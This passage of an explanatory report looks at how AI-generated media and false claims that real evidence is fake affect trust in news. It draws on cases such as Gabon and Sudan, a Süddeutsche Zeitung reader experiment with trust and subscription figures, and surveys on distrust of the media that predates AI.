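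The tactic also predates today's AI. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by talking about "fake photos". Schiff and colleagues also mention a video of Gabon's president looking healthy. People alleged it was a deepfake, which helped spur a failed coup. That case shows how much harm a false allegation can do in an unstable country, although the plotters may have had other reasons to act.

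In real life, other people can dispute a false claim that real evidence is AI-generated. When the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said on social media that a recording was AI-generated, most commenters disagreed, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026). They thought AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes and local jargon, an argument that will weaken as AI improves. Simon and Altay note that investigators can also look for footage of the same event from other angles. Simon and Altay know of no systematic research showing that blaming AI has widely succeeded in changing major political narratives.

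A false claim may be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a defendant at the International Criminal Court could benefit from calling a video synthetic without convincing the judges. The prosecution might, for example, have to spend months proving that the video is real. No measurements so far support this prediction about procedure.

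Cameras could attach a digital signature to each recording to show where it came from. This would protect signed recordings, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that it would make unsigned ones easier to deny. Suppose half of all videos are fake, and 75% of the videos a viewer accepts are real. If 80% of real videos then carried a signature and no fakes did, only 37.5% of the unsigned videos the viewer accepts would be real. Most of the harm would fall on people who have older phones or a good reason to stay anonymous.

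### An experiment with a German newspaper's readers

If doubt spreads, people could give up on news or turn to outlets they already trust. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two short, randomly assigned quizzes. In one, they tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones and got an average of 28% of the questions right. In the other, they named the countries where news pictures were taken and averaged 88%.

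The AI quiz increased readers' worry about disinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in every outlet they rated, including the newspaper that had sent them the quiz.

| Source | Trust after the geography quiz | Change due to the AI quiz | Change relative to that trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF, public broadcasters | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
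| *Bild*, a tabloid | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

Daily visits by readers in the AI quiz group rose by about 2.5% over the next three days compared with the other group, although the difference faded and was no longer statistically significant after the first five days. But five months later, about 2.9% of the AI quiz group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 4.1% of the other group. Campante and colleagues estimate that this was worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

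They explain the result with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but good outlets can limit the damage by checking what they publish. A good outlet can then lose some trust and still gain readers because its competitors have become worse. The figures fit this model, since the most trusted outlets lost the smallest proportion of their trust.

The experiment partly supports both sides. Doubt spread to true reporting, as people who worry about flooding predict, but only slightly. Demand for authentic reporting rose, as Simon and Altay expected, and the experiment measured this by what people did rather than what they said.

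This study is much weaker evidence about the general public. About 94% of the participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers' visits essentially did not change. The newspaper also ran the quiz itself, which may have reminded subscribers of what they were paying for. Taking a quiz about how hard fakes are to spot may also affect people differently from seeing fakes for months.

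The changes in attitude may not have lasted either. In February 2026, a follow-up survey with a different sample of 1,683 people found no effect on concern about disinformation or on trust. In that sample, trust in the newspaper was so close to the maximum that a small fall would have been hard to detect.

In *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, Campante and colleagues (2025) registered a larger trial with about 150,000 newspaper subscribers. One group received an article with tips and a quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another received an unrelated article, and a third received no email. Comparing the groups could help separate the effect of the lesson about AI from the effect of the newspaper's attention to its readers.

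### How much distrust is older than AI

AI can't have caused most of today's distrust of the media. In four of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, only 23–33% of people in the comparison groups said they trusted the media, and the last of the four took place in the month ChatGPT came out. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul et al., 2025) cites research from 2018 on a global decline in trust in news. Nathaniel Persily told Axios that Americans increasingly doubt what elite institutions tell them, and that AI "exacerbates that trend".

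AI's measured contribution to these harms is small so far. The quiz lowered trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* by less than 1%, and a single false claim of misinformation had no detectable effect on trust in the media compared with silence. Years of hearing such claims might have more effect, but no experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

Surveys show that people are unsure about what they see, but not how much of their distrust comes from AI. In a March 2026 survey in Hungary, about half of the people who had seen deepfake videos said they had been unsure whether one was real. Such doubt is a sensible reaction to a good fake and doesn't necessarily make people distrust the news. Even if surveys found that trust in news had fallen since 2022, AI would be only one possible cause, along with politicians' attacks on journalists and mistakes by the news media.

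Institutions could also damage trust through their own use of AI. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon considers this a greater danger than persuasion. People in many countries already dislike the use of AI by governments, parties and news media, and they might lose faith in elections if they think politicians are using AI to meddle, even if politicians rarely do.

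One test of this concern is mildly reassuring. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. However, participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from, so many may not have noticed that the image was AI-generated. A scandal over a misleading AI image could also have a much larger effect.

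People may also get tired. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until proven otherwise. Nobody has measured how many people react this way, or how many of them stop following politics.

People who stop trusting mainstream news may look for information elsewhere. Rasul et al. cite earlier research in which sceptical people turned to alternative news channels. A *Süddeutsche Zeitung* subscriber who becomes worried about fakes can return to a reliable newspaper, but someone who already distrusts newspapers may turn to a favourite influencer, who may not check what they share. The most useful next experiment would give the same quiz to people who don't regularly follow any news outlet, then track what they read.
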